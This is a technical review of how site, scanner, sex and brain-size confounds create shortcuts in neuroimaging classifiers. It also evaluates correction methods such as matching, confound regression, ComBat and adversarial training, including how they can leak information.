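Information about the site is more worrying in a network trained to detect a disease than in one trained to identify the site. Souza, Winder and colleagues tested for it in a Parkinson's classifier that was 74% accurate. The early layers of such a classifier turn a scan into a set of features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them to produce the diagnosis. The researchers froze everything except the last layer, which they replaced with a probe, a new layer trained to predict something other than the diagnosis.

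| What the last layer predicted | Number of categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease (original classifier) | 2 | 74% |
| Sex | 2 | 75% |
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% |
| Site | 41 | 71% |

The accuracy figure for sex overstates how well the probe distinguished men from women, because 262 of the 402 people in the test set were men and labelling everyone male would be 65% accurate. The probe identified 92% of the men but only 45% of the women, for a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. The figures for scanner and site are much further above chance.

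These results show that the frozen features contain information about the scanner and the site, but not that the classifier uses it. Suppose one feature tracks the disease and another tracks the scanner, and the original last layer gives the second a weight of zero. A probe would then identify the scanner perfectly, even though changing the scanner would never change a diagnosis.

A successful probe also does not show that the network learned about site during training. Rahbar ran the same kind of test on three networks. The site scores from their deepest layers were 0.948 for a network trained on about 41,000 brain scans, 0.926 for one trained on CT scans, and 0.956 for an untrained copy with random weights. Random layers evidently preserve enough of the image to identify where it came from. Souza, Winder and colleagues did not test an untrained network, so some or all of the site information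 they found may have passed through the Parkinson's classifier in the same way.

Even a perfect disease detector would reveal something about the site a scan came from in this database. If a network correctly finds Parkinson's disease in a scan, the scan can't have come from OASIS. With 41 sites, this would help a probe identify the site only a little, but the right baseline is still above chance.

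The researchers used a mediation analysis to try to determine whether the network used the site and scanner information it encoded. This analysis estimates how much of the relationship between a person's true and predicted diagnoses runs through a third variable, in this case the site or scanner that the probe assigned to the scan. The estimated effect through site was 1.50, about the same as the direct effect of 1.49. The estimated effect through scanner was 0.73, compared with a direct effect of 2.00. They didn't run the analysis for sex because 46% of both the men and the women had Parkinson's disease, so sex didn't help predict the diagnosis.

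This is suggestive, but the probe and the disease classifier use the same frozen features, so their outputs can be related even if neither influences the other. Differences in recruitment could also produce the result. If one centre had patients at a later stage of the disease, a classifier that detected the disease itself would give them higher scores, and the analysis could attribute those scores to site.

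### Removing site from a trained classifier

A more direct test is to remove the information about site and see how much worse the classifier gets. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, using T1-weighted scans of 426 people with Parkinson's disease and 409 healthy people from nine sites. They trained a classifier in the usual way, then used a second model to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the classifier's features would have been without the influence of site.

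An earlier paper from the same group, Vigneshwaran, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Improved multi-site Parkinson's disease classification using neuroimaging data with counterfactual inference*, explains how a counterfactual of this kind works. Its central tool is a normalising flow, a network that converts measurements into simple random noise and can run backwards to recover them exactly. The calculation has three steps:

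1. Convert a person's measurements into noise values, which describe how the person differs from others at the same site.
2. Change the site label and keep the noise values.
3. Run the network backwards to get the measurements that this person would have had at the other site.

For example, suppose the hippocampus averages 3.0 ml at site A, with a standard deviation of 0.2 ml, and 3.4 ml at site B, with a standard deviation of 0.3 ml. Someone at site A whose hippocampus measures 3.2 ml is one standard deviation above that site's average. Their counterfactual measurement at site B is therefore 3.7 ml, which is one standard deviation above the average there. A normalising flow follows the same principle but can learn more complicated conversions.

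The 2023 study applied the method to the volumes of 69 brain regions and to total intracranial volume. A Parkinson's classifier trained on five sites labelled every person from a sixth, BioCog, as healthy. Its weighted F1 score, which combines the share of each group that a model correctly identifies with the share of its labels that are correct, was 0.36. After the researchers converted the BioCog volumes to resemble those of a site in the training data, the score rose to between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the site they chose. ComBat, a standard correction for site effects, raised it to 0.50. Site differences can therefore make a classifier fail even when its only inputs are 70 volumes rather than the images themselves.

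In the 2026 study, the researchers changed the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer and left the scans unchanged. Removing information about site from the activations lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65. Since chance is 0.5, the classifier lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Removing information about sex changed the AUC by only 0.004.

The result for sex makes sense if the nine sites resemble the larger Calgary database, where Parkinson's disease was equally common in men and women. Using sex would then not help a classifier identify the disease, even if a probe could easily detect sex.

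The reliability of the 0.09 drop in AUC depends on how well the second model separated site from disease. The 2023 version assumed that site affects every measurement and that the measurements don't affect one another, and it didn't use the diagnosis. If one site has mostly patients and another mostly controls, a conversion that ignores diagnosis will also remove some of the disease's real effect, and the drop would then overstate how much the classifier relied on site. The drop would understate that reliance if the conversion left traces of site. Even so, it is much better evidence of a shortcut than a probe can give, because it measures a change in the classifier's own performance.

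### Brain outlines and image contrast

Processing can reduce site effects or make them worse. Many researchers remove the skull and scalp from structural scans before training, a step called skull-stripping. This prevents a network from using the face or the thickness of the skull, but it leaves the brain with a sharp outline against a black background.

Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that networks use brain shape to classify scans from different databases, even when shape isn't clinically relevant. Standard alignment doesn't prevent this because it shifts, rotates, stretches and slants the brain as a whole, which leaves most details of its outline intact. The effect disappeared when the researchers added deformable registration, which bends each brain until its outline matches the others.

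A study that takes its patients from one database and its controls from another could produce a classifier that tells the two groups apart by the outline of the brain. Deformable registration removes differences in shape, but some of these may be real signs of illness, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain.

Contrast is another possible source. Avci and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, separated the anatomy in a scan from its contrast to test how well each predicts demographic characteristics. Contrast alone predicted them less well, and what a model learned from it in one dataset did not carry over to other sites. External validation should therefore expose a model that relies on contrast.

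### Shortcuts created on purpose

Researchers can also build a confound into the training data and test whether a network uses it. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, did this with sex and race in structural scans.

They first checked that networks can recognise sex and race at all. Across three datasets and two types of network, F1 scores were 0.87 to 0.94 for sex. For race, they were 0.97 to 0.99 for White people and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black people, who were a small minority in every dataset. One of the datasets was the Human Connectome Project, which scanned everyone on the same machine, so differences between scanners can't explain the result there. Leakage between relatives might partly explain it, because the project includes many siblings, who usually share a race. The paper mentions keeping individuals separate between the training and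 test sets, but doesn't mention doing the same for families.

The researchers then trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. In the biased training sets, most patients were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other. The test set reversed this pattern. A network that had learned only the signs of the disease should do about as well as before, but one that used sex should do worse.

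Performance dropped significantly, and more for patients than for healthy people. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that had been common in training and fell for those that had been rare. Performance dropped less when the researchers did the same with race. However, the Alzheimer's dataset included only 85 Black people, too few to create an equally strong imbalance, so the smaller drop doesn't show that race is a weaker shortcut.

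They also compared heat maps of the brain regions each network relied on. The regions that became more important after biased training tended to be the ones a sex classifier also used, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. These correlations are partly an artifact of the method, because the researchers calculated both sets of changes by subtracting the same baseline ranking. When they accounted for this with a permutation test, three of the six comparisons for sex and race were significant. A follow-up, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), turns the comparison into a general score for how heavily a network relies on a shortcut. It also reports that weakening the regions involved can raise accuracy for the group that the network classifies least accurately.

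The main experiment is convincing because the researchers controlled the imbalance. It shows that a network will use sex to diagnose Alzheimer's disease if the two are correlated in the training data. How often this happens in practice depends on how unbalanced real training sets are.

### Site effects in resting-state fMRI

An early attempt to classify autism from resting-state scans pooled across sites was much less accurate than earlier single-site studies, which had distinguished autistic people from controls with about 80% accuracy. Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013), in *Multisite functional connectivity MRI classification of autism*, tried to replicate those results with 447 autistic people and 517 controls from 16 sites. They used correlations between 7,266 small regions, which gave 26.4 million connections per person. Their best accuracy was 60.0%, and their accuracy with all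 the connections was 55.7%, compared with 53.6% for labelling everyone a control.

Even the 60% may be slightly too high. It was the best of several results, each from a different set of connections, and the researchers chose the cut-off score using the same people they were testing.

The earlier classifiers can't have relied on the scanner if a single machine scanned everyone. The drop in accuracy more likely occurred because the earlier samples were small, because they included a narrower range of autistic people, or because differences between sites obscured a real pattern. Accuracy was higher at sites with longer scans, which suggests that noisy measurements were part of the problem.

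Nielsen and colleagues tried to prevent their classifier from using site, by adjusting each connection for the average at that person's site. They tested one person at a time and trained on everyone else, including people from the same site. Leaving out a whole site at a time would have been a harder test.

More recent work confirms that site can be reliably identified from connectivity. Rahbar trained a linear classifier on the connectivity matrices of 534 people from six ABIDE sites, and it scored 0.81 for site, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of about 84%. Site was easier to predict from connectivity than any other characteristic that he tested.

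The same problem affects foundation models, which are large networks trained on many unlabelled scans for other researchers to reuse. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested two built for fMRI in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*. BrainLM learned by filling in hidden stretches of the signals from 424 brain regions. SwiFT works on the full moving image and learned by comparing pieces of scans. Each model converts a scan into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researchers trained simple classifiers on these embeddings.

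ADHD-200 is a collection of scans from people with and without attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The best classifier using BrainLM's embeddings of these scans identified which of nine sites a scan came from with 94% accuracy, and the best using SwiFT's reached 89%. Classifiers predicted diagnosis with 65% to 71% accuracy. After a ComBat correction, one classifier could still identify the site from BrainLM's embeddings 64% of the time.

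Hardware doesn't fully explain the site signature. Three of the nine "sites" were batches of scans from Peking University made with identical scanners and settings, yet the third batch still formed a distinct cluster in BrainLM's embeddings. Adjusting for age and sex had little effect on the clusters, so the cause may be some other difference in recruitment or a change in the scanner over time.

To show what happens when site and diagnosis coincide, Tao and colleagues then trained classifiers on SwiFT's embeddings of different subsets of scans from one Peking batch and from the Kennedy Krieger Institute (KKI) in Baltimore.

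| Groups to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patients and controls, Peking only | 76.9% |
| Patients and controls, KKI only | 72.0% |
| Patients and controls, both sites pooled | 60.8% |
| Peking controls and KKI patients | 100% |
| Peking patients and KKI controls | 100% |
| Peking controls and KKI controls | 100% |
| Peking patients and KKI patients | 100% |

The perfect score in the fourth row must come mostly from site, although on its own it could be mistaken for evidence of a perfect test for the disorder. The classifiers were at best 77% accurate when site could not help them. The fifth row shows that a classifier does just as well when the sites swap roles, and the last two show that it can tell the sites apart perfectly when there is no difference in diagnosis.

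The drop to 60.8% after pooling is weaker evidence than the perfect scores, because it could much more easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 26, 25 and 51 people. If those were the sizes, the separate classifiers together got 38 of the 51 people right and the pooled one got 31, a difference of only seven.

The two foundation models may not have learned to recognise sites during training. Rahbar passed connectivity matrices through five layers of random weights, which preserved information about site but not about age. He didn't test a trained fMRI model, but his result shows that information about site in an embedding can come straight from the scans.

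### People who don't fit the sample's pattern

Recruitment can create a shortcut even when everyone is scanned at the same site, because characteristics that are separate in principle often occur together in a sample. In *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such shortcuts in models that use functional connectivity to predict whether people score high or low on cognitive tests.

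In a new dataset collected at Yale, their models beat chance on 14 of 16 tests. The researchers retrained each model 100 times with different subsets of people and counted how often it misclassified each person. For most tests, the models were consistently right about most people and consistently wrong about a smaller group. If the errors were random, most people would have been misclassified about half the time.

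The people in the smaller group tended to have test scores that were unusual for someone with their background. In this sample, people with more education generally scored higher, and the models often misclassified highly educated people with low scores and less educated people with high scores. Age and race showed similar patterns, although neither was an input to the models. The models often misclassified high scorers from racialised groups as low scorers, and White low scorers as high scorers.

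Head movement was one of the strongest predictors of error. The models more often misclassified high scorers who moved more in the scanner (a rank correlation of 0.48 between movement and error) and low scorers who moved less (−0.40). Additional corrections for movement had little effect on the models' accuracy or pattern of errors. Similar trends appeared in two other datasets, including the Human Connectome Project, although the characteristics that predicted error varied.

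In a further test, they trained models only on people who had been classified correctly in one dataset, then applied them to people who had been misclassified in another. The models did worse than chance, and reversing the direction of their connections raised their accuracy to between 64% and 76%. This is weak evidence that connectivity has the opposite meaning in the two groups. The researchers had chosen the second group because a similar model got them wrong, so another model that had learned the same pattern would be expected to get them wrong too. The link between errors and people's backgrounds is better evidence, because the selection didn't guarantee it.

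In most cases, connectivity was still significantly related to test scores after Greene and colleagues controlled for all the characteristics they measured, so these models weren't predicting background alone. A model can combine a real relationship with a shortcut, and its overall accuracy may look respectable because most people in the sample fit the pattern.

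## Methods for removing confounds, and how they fail

Researchers can deal with a confound before training by choosing whom to include or by adjusting the data. They can also deal with it during training by penalising the network for encoding it. All of these methods need a record of the confound.

Adding brain size as an input to a classifier that predicts sex doesn't control for brain size. In ordinary statistics, adding it to a model as a variable adjusts the other variables' coefficients for it. But researchers judge a classifier by its accuracy, and the extra input can only help the classifier guess sex, as Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) point out in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*.

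### Choosing comparable people

Matching means choosing a subsample in which the groups do not differ on the confound. To match men and women on brain size, a researcher keeps mostly men with smaller brains and women with larger ones. If brain size has the same distribution in both sexes, it can't predict sex on its own, whether it affects the scans in a simple or a complicated way.

The main drawback of matching is that it discards data. If the groups start out equal in size, the share of people that exact matching can keep is at most the overlap between the groups' distributions of the confound. In the Human Connectome Project sample where men's and women's intracranial volumes differed by *d* = 1.86, that overlap is 35%, so a researcher would have to discard about two-thirds of the people. Matching on several confounds at once usually discards even more.

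Snoek and colleagues tried matching with structural scans of 217 people. They removed people until brain size and sex no longer correlated significantly, which eliminated 46% of the sample in an analysis of grey matter and 40% in an analysis of white matter. This criterion is looser than exact matching. In a sample of 117 people, a correlation of 0.15 between brain size and sex is not significant, but it corresponds to a *d* of about 0.3, enough to classify sex from brain size with 56% accuracy.

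Snoek and colleagues expected matching to lower their classifier's score, but the score rose in many of the grey matter analyses. To find out why, they simulated 1,000 datasets and examined the one in which matching raised performance most, from 0.59 to 0.80. A classifier trained on the people who remained after matching misclassified about 20% of them, but about 75% of those whom matching had removed. This simulated case was deliberately extreme, but the real scans showed the same tendency. They concluded that matching inflates accuracy by removing people who are hard to classify, and that researchers shouldn't use it to control for confounds.

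That conclusion is too strong. Their results do show that a score from a matched sample may not apply to the whole population, and More and colleagues object that men and women matched on brain size come from the extremes of their groups. But a study of whether male and female brains of the same size differ needs these people, and some features may really predict sex better among them.

### Subtracting what the confound predicts

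Confound regression keeps everyone in the sample. For each feature, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts the feature from the confound, then replaces the feature with what the line can't explain:

*x*′ = *x* − (*a* + *b* · *c*)

Here *x* is a person's original value, *c* is their value on the confound, *a* and *b* are the intercept and slope of the line, and *x*′ is the residual feature. Suppose a connection averages 0.30 in people with a brain volume of 1,500 ml and rises by 0.02 for every extra 100 ml. The line predicts 0.34 for someone with 1,700 ml. If their measured value is 0.39, their residual is 0.05.

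The same calculation can handle several confounds at once. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* applied it to functional connectivity, with confounds including age, sex, head motion, brain size, scanner bed position and gradual drift during data collection. The calculation assumes that each feature changes linearly with each confound, unless the researcher adds other terms such as age squared, and that the same relationship holds for new people.

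More and colleagues used this method to remove brain size and age from their resting-state data before classifying sex. They compared whole-data regression, in which they fitted the lines to the entire sample before cross-validation, with an in-fold version, in which they fitted them to the training part only and then applied them to both the training and test parts. Without correction, classification from connectivity reached an AUC of 0.874. Both versions lowered performance, and whole-data regression brought balanced accuracy close to chance.

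The in-fold estimates were closer to the models' performance on 54 new people from the same project, so More and colleagues recommend the in-fold version. This is fairly weak evidence, because an accuracy measured on 54 people has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Most of the models also did better on the new people than in cross-validation, which suggests this group was easier to classify.

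Whole-data regression lowers the score even though it lets information from the test cases into the training data. More and colleagues attribute the drop to more aggressive removal of the confound, but Snoek and colleagues give a more precise explanation. Whole-data regression leaves each feature uncorrelated with brain size across the full sample, and therefore less correlated with sex than would be expected by chance. If a connection happens to be slightly higher in men in the training data, it will tend to be slightly lower in men in the test data, because the two differences have to cancel out. A classifier that learns the training difference will therefore tend to get the test cases wrong. In Snoek and colleagues' simulations with random data, accuracy fell to 0% when there were 1,000 features and the confound correlated perfectly with the label. In-fold regression brought accuracy back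 to chance, the correct result for random data.

More and colleagues also found that no linear combination of the corrected features could predict brain size in the training data. This was guaranteed, because the corrected features are residuals from a linear regression on brain size, and any weighted sum of residuals is uncorrelated with the confound in the data used to fit the regression. When they used the same regression lines to correct new people's features, some correlation with brain size returned. They argue that this correlation couldn't have driven the models' performance, since the models were trained on confound-free data. This doesn't follow, because a model's output can be unrelated to brain size in one sample and related to it in another.

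Results were mixed on their second dataset, the 484 people scanned near New York. They tried reusing the lines from the training data, fitting new lines to the second dataset, and fitting one set of lines to both datasets together. The combined approach performed worst for connectivity and best for regional homogeneity. Regional homogeneity measures how similar the signals of neighbouring voxels are. Its corrected features still correlated with brain size in both datasets, so the good performance may have come from the confound.

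A linear correction can also leave information about the confound that only a nonlinear model can use. Suppose a connection varies more among people with large heads than among those with small heads, but has the same average in both groups. The fitted line is flat, so regression changes nothing, yet a neural network could estimate a person's head size from how far many such connections are from their averages. Snoek and colleagues suggest using a nonlinear model for the correction when the classifier is nonlinear. This helps only if the correction can represent the same patterns as the classifier.

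One way to check whether a correction has removed a confound is to train a model at least as flexible as the classifier to predict the confound from the corrected features, then test it on new people. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* used a similar test to compare regression with two forms of matching, checking whether a model could still predict sex and recruitment site after each correction.

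### When a correction adds information

Confound regression can also add information about the confound to the features, a problem Hamdan and colleagues call confound-leakage. To demonstrate the worst case, they used the label itself as the confound, so a successful correction should have removed everything a model could use.

The data came from a bank, and the task was to predict whether a customer would open a term deposit. The model was a decision tree, which sorts cases by applying a series of cut-offs to their features. The researchers trained it on 70% of the customers and tested it on the rest, in four conditions:

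1. With the original features, the AUC was 0.75.
2. After they regressed each feature on the label, the AUC rose to 0.98, although the corrected features were almost identical to the originals (a median correlation of 0.99).
3. They then shuffled each original feature among the customers, which destroyed its relationship with the label. The AUC fell to 0.48, about chance.
4. When they regressed the shuffled features on the label, the AUC rose to 0.99. The shuffled features contained no useful information, so the correction must have added it.

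For example, suppose a feature that is always 0 or 1 averages 0.52 among patients and 0.50 among controls. When a confound has only two values, regression subtracts each group's average from its members' values.

| Group | Original value | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0 | −0.52 |
| Control | 0 | −0.50 |
| Patient | 1 | 0.48 |
| Control | 1 | 0.50 |

Before the correction, the feature can classify people with only 51% accuracy. Afterwards, each value occurs in only one group, so a decision tree can separate the groups perfectly with three cut-offs. A linear model can't separate them perfectly, because the groups alternate along the scale and now have the same average.

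In-fold regression doesn't prevent this. To correct a test case, the researcher has to enter that person's confound value into the formula, and the corrected data can reveal that value. In the bank experiment, the value was the label itself. With an ordinary confound, the leaked information helps the classifier only to the extent that the confound predicts the label.

Continuous features, such as functional connectivity, can also leak, even though the mechanism in the table shouldn't apply to them directly. This can happen if their distributions are skewed or have several peaks, because regression can shift one group's values into a gap between another group's peaks. Hamdan and colleagues simulated 100 skewed features unrelated to the target and regressed them on the target. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then explained 23% of the target's variation. With normally distributed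 features, it explained none. Leakage grew with the number of features, which is a concern for a matrix of 12,720 connections.

Neural networks are also vulnerable to this leakage. When Hamdan and colleagues regressed the target out of the features in ten benchmark datasets, a small neural network improved on seven of them, whereas logistic regression got worse, as it should. They also created weaker confounds, with correlations to the target of 0.2 to 0.8, and found signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets.

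Their clinical example used speech recordings from 126 people to detect attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Correcting for age, sex, education and depression raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, and correcting for depression alone raised it to 0.91. With shuffled features, correcting for depression still gave an AUC of 0.84. A clinic that adopted this model would largely be diagnosing the disorder from depression scores, whose influence the correction was supposed to remove.

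Accuracy can rise after correction either because the correction leaks or because it uncovers a real signal that the confound was masking. Hamdan and colleagues therefore recommend the shuffled-feature check, which shuffles each feature, applies the correction, and trains the model again. If the model beats chance, the correction is leaking. A score at chance is less conclusive. In one of their simulations, the leak depended on how the feature and the confound varied together, so ordinary shuffling destroyed it along with the real signal and the check missed it.

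In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) used 264 features of speech to predict 66 measures of cognitive performance in 231 healthy adults, after correcting the features for sex, age and education. The predictions explained more than 10% of the variation in only two measures, both completion times on a test of attention and task switching. The predictions got worse without the correction, even though the model then had more information to use, so the researchers inferred that the correction was leaking information about the confounds into the features.

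The before-and-after differences were small, but a permutation test supports the inference for one of the two measures. The model explained 26% of the variation in completion times on the first part of the test, but shuffled features did at least as well 20% of the time. It explained 21% on the second part, and shuffled features did as well less than 2% of the time, so speech probably contributed to that result. Kuhles and colleagues note that their original results agreed with earlier research and would have been easy to believe.

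### Adjusting for site with ComBat

Site is a category rather than a quantity, and it can affect the spread of a feature as well as its average. ComBat, which researchers first developed for gene expression data, corrects both. It models each feature as

*y* = *α* + **x***β* + *γ* + *δe*

where *α* is the feature's overall level, **x** holds the characteristics that the researcher wants to preserve, such as age, and *β* holds their effects. The site adds a shift, *γ*, and multiplies the remaining variation, *e*, by a scaling factor, *δ*. Once ComBat has estimated these values, it calculates

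corrected *y* = (*y* − *α* − **x***β* − *γ*) / *δ* + *α* + **x***β*

For example, suppose a connection averages 0.40 overall, and one site lowers it by 0.06 and makes it 1.5 times as variable. If someone scanned there has a value of 0.25 and there are no characteristics to preserve, the corrected value is (0.25 − 0.40 + 0.06) / 1.5 + 0.40 = 0.34.

Estimates of a site's effect are noisy when the site is small, so ComBat pulls each feature's estimate towards the site's typical effect across all features, as *Site effects how-to and when* explains. This reduces the noise but can leave some of the site effect in the data, as *ComBat Harmonization With and Without Empirical Bayes Estimation for Resting-State Functional Connectivity* found in adolescents with mild brain injuries.

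ComBat assumes that the remaining variation is normally distributed and that a site affects each feature only by shifting and scaling it, according to *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*. It doesn't correct differences between sites in how features vary together. A network that multiplies pairs of connections could still use those differences to identify the scanner.

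ComBat also adds back the effects of any characteristics the researcher chose to preserve, which can include confounds. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* applied ComBat to functional connectivity before training a neural network to detect depression, and included head motion among the preserved characteristics. This keeps the linear effect of motion in the data, so the network could have used it.

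Like regression, ComBat can cause leakage if researchers apply it to a whole dataset before cross-validation. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* demonstrates this for age prediction with scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites, and provides a version of ComBat that learns its corrections only from the training data.

### Losing real differences

The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) says site correction rests on the hypothesis that researchers can reduce site bias while preserving biological information. This is difficult when site and label are closely related. If one site scans mostly women and another mostly men, ComBat can't separate scanner differences from sex differences, and it removes both unless the researcher specifies sex as a variable to preserve.

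Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) measured how much leakage during harmonization distorts results in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*. They classified sex from structural scans in two situations. In the first, women made up 95% of the people at one site and 5% at the other. In the second, every site had equal numbers of men and women.

| Correction | AUC, sexes concentrated at different sites | AUC, sexes balanced at every site |
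|---|---|---|
| None | 0.969 | 0.918 |
| ComBat, sex not preserved | 0.703 | 0.919 |
| ComBat, sex preserved | 0.967 | 0.918 |

ComBat removed much of the information about sex when the sexes were concentrated at different sites, and made almost no difference when they were balanced across sites. The same happened with age. When each of four sites covered a different age range, the average error in predicted age rose from 6.2 to 15.9 years, and the model predicted roughly the same age for everyone.

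To preserve sex differences, ComBat must be given the sex of every test case it corrects. This leaks the label and makes the method useless for new people, whose sex the model is supposed to predict.

Nieto and colleagues propose correcting each test case twice, once as if the person were male and once as if they were female, and getting a prediction from each version. A second model, trained on how these pairs of predictions relate to the true label, then makes the final prediction. On simulated data whose only useful signal came from the site, this method reduced balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, so it removed most of the shortcut but not all of it.

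The method's AUC of 0.968 for sex in the unbalanced sample is harder to interpret, because knowing the site would be enough to classify 95% of those people correctly. A high score there doesn't show that the method removed the shortcut. Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same dilemma in *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies*. They found that existing ways of building site correction into a prediction model leak information, leave site effects behind or weaken real associations. Their own method fills in each test case's missing label with several plausible values.

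Studies of patients can instead estimate site effects from the controls alone, then apply the correction to everyone. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification* does this for autism, because including patients in the estimate could weaken the differences that the disorder causes. The approach needs enough controls at every site, and it assumes that a scanner affects patients' images in the same way as controls'. Confound-leakage can also still occur. When Hamdan and colleagues fitted the confound regression in their depression analysis to healthy people only, a classifier using shuffled features still reached an AUC of 0.79.

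Confound regression can remove real differences in the same way. Suppose a connection is stronger in men by an amount *d*, for reasons that have nothing to do with brain size, and doesn't vary with brain size among men or among women. Because men have both larger brains and higher values, a line fitted to everyone will still slope upwards. If the groups are equal in size and their average brain sizes are *D* standard deviations apart, subtracting the line leaves a difference of

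*d* / (1 + *D*²/4)

With *D* = 1.86, the correction leaves only 54% of the original difference, even though brain size caused none of it. Estimating the slope within each sex would avoid this loss if brain size affects the connection in the same way in both.

The drop that More and colleagues saw after regression is therefore ambiguous. Their classifier may have relied on brain size, or the correction may have removed real functional differences that correlate with brain size. In Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), *Confounds in neuroimaging*, correcting brain features for grip strength also made sex harder to predict, but this is little evidence that the classifiers had relied on grip strength.

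### Penalising a network for encoding the confound

Adversarial training builds the correction into the neural network. A second network, called the adversary, learns to predict the confound from the features that the main network's early layers extract. The two train in alternation. First the adversary adjusts its weights to predict the confound, such as site, as accurately as possible. Then the main network adjusts its own weights to minimise

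*L*(label) − *λ* · *L*(site)

where each *L* is a prediction error and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the minus sign, the early layers improve their total by making the label easier to predict and the site harder to predict.

Adversarial training has two advantages over linear regression. The adversary can detect nonlinear patterns, so training can penalize traces of the confound that regression misses. The trained network also doesn't need a new person's confound value as input, which prevents confound leakage through the correction formula.

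The method assumes that the adversary can detect any information that a classifier could use. An adversary that performs at chance may have failed to detect information that a larger or better-trained one would find. Hamdan and colleagues list this kind of unlearning among the alternatives to regression, but warn that it may have its own pitfalls.

It also works poorly when the confound and the label are closely related. In the earlier example of two hospitals with a 90:10 split of patients and controls, a network that detected the illness perfectly and ignored the scanner would still let the adversary guess the hospital correctly 90% of the time. A heavy penalty would therefore push the network to discard information about the illness. Applying the penalty only to controls removes this conflict, because they all have the same diagnosis. But the network could still learn, without penalty,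 a scanner effect that appears only in patients' scans.

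## Sex prediction when brain size or strength is held equal

Brain size alone predicts a person's sex with about 82% accuracy, so researchers have tested how accurate classifiers are after controlling for brain size. Published accuracies range from about 60% to more than 92%, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers controlled for size. Teams that subtracted the effect of brain size mostly report large drops in accuracy, whereas teams that matched men and women on size report small ones.

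### How far accuracy falls when size is irrelevant

Because regression can also remove real sex differences, a drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself that the classifier relied on brain size. It is more useful to compare the drop with the one we would expect if the classifier had never relied on brain size.

Suppose a classifier's score separates the sexes by *D* standard deviations and is unrelated to brain size among men and among women. Suppose also that men's and women's brain sizes differ by *S* standard deviations. If the groups are equal in size, the values are normally distributed and the classifier is linear, the difference that remains after regression is

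*D*′ = *D* / √[(1 + *S*²/4)² + *D*²*S*²/16]

The first term under the root reflects the part of the sex difference that regression removes. The second reflects added noise, because regression subtracts a multiple of each person's brain size from a score that was unrelated to brain size.

In the Human Connectome Project, *S* is 1.86, so the correction would lower a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 66%, or from 90% to 72%. Even a perfect classifier that never used brain size would fall to 86%.

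### Functional connectivity

The 2018 study by Zhang, Dougherty and colleagues is one of the few that corrected functional connectivity for brain size. Ebel and colleagues list it with three studies of structural scans in which accuracy also dropped to between 59% and 70% after such a correction. The drop is weak evidence that the connectivity classifier relied on brain size, because the accuracy of a classifier that did not use brain size could easily have fallen as far.

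Matching avoids this problem. In Weis and colleagues' study, matching men and women on grey matter volume lowered the best region's accuracy only from 75.1% to 71.8%. Most of the information about sex in that region's connections therefore seems to be independent of grey matter volume. But men and women with equal grey matter volume can still differ in head size, so this is not quite the same as matching on intracranial volume.

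Ebel and colleagues also describe a 2012 study by Wang and colleagues that matched 35 men and 35 women on brain volume. A support vector machine classified their sex with 89% accuracy, but it used structural and resting-state scans together, so the result doesn't show how much the resting-state scans contributed. With 70 people, the accuracy has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

*Sex classification from functional brain connectivity*, a more recent study from the research centre in Jülich where Weis is based, did not correct for brain size. Its classifiers, trained on the Human Connectome Project, averaged 73.5% accuracy in the best tenth of brain regions during cross-validation. The corresponding averages on four other datasets were 58% to 60%. This drop is indirect evidence that the classifiers had not found a reliable way to measure head size, which should have worked on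 the other datasets too. They could still have relied on size, though, because the traces it leaves in connectivity may depend on the scanner and the processing software.

### Structural scans

Researchers disagree more about structural scans. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues (2020) predicted sex from grey matter volumes with more than 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 60% after one type of correction for total intracranial volume. They concluded that sex differences in grey matter, taken together, largely depend on the difference in total intracranial volume.

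Their correction divides each region's volume by total intracranial volume raised to a power, *β*, which differs between regions because they don't all scale in proportion to the whole brain. A region with *β* = 0.8 should be about 11% larger in a brain that is 14% larger. But if researchers estimate *β* from men and women together, it can absorb sex differences unrelated to size, just as a regression line can.

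Ebel and colleagues, at the University of Greifswald, instead matched men and women on intracranial volume. They sorted their 3,298 German adults into steps of 10 ml and kept equal numbers of men and women in each step, which left 1,166 people. They then trained two models on maps of grey matter, a logistic regression with a separate weight for every voxel and a convolutional neural network. To find out how much accuracy they lost by training on fewer people, they also trained both models on unmatched random samples of 1,166 people.

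| Training sample | Model | Accuracy on other people from the German sample | Accuracy on the Human Connectome Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,298 people | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| All 3,298 people | Neural network | 91.4% | 85.2% |
| 1,166 matched people | Logistic regression | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| 1,166 matched people | Neural network | 88.1% | 76.4% |
| 1,166 random people | Logistic regression | 92.2% | 87.7% |
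| 1,166 random people | Neural network | 87.3% | 80.5% |

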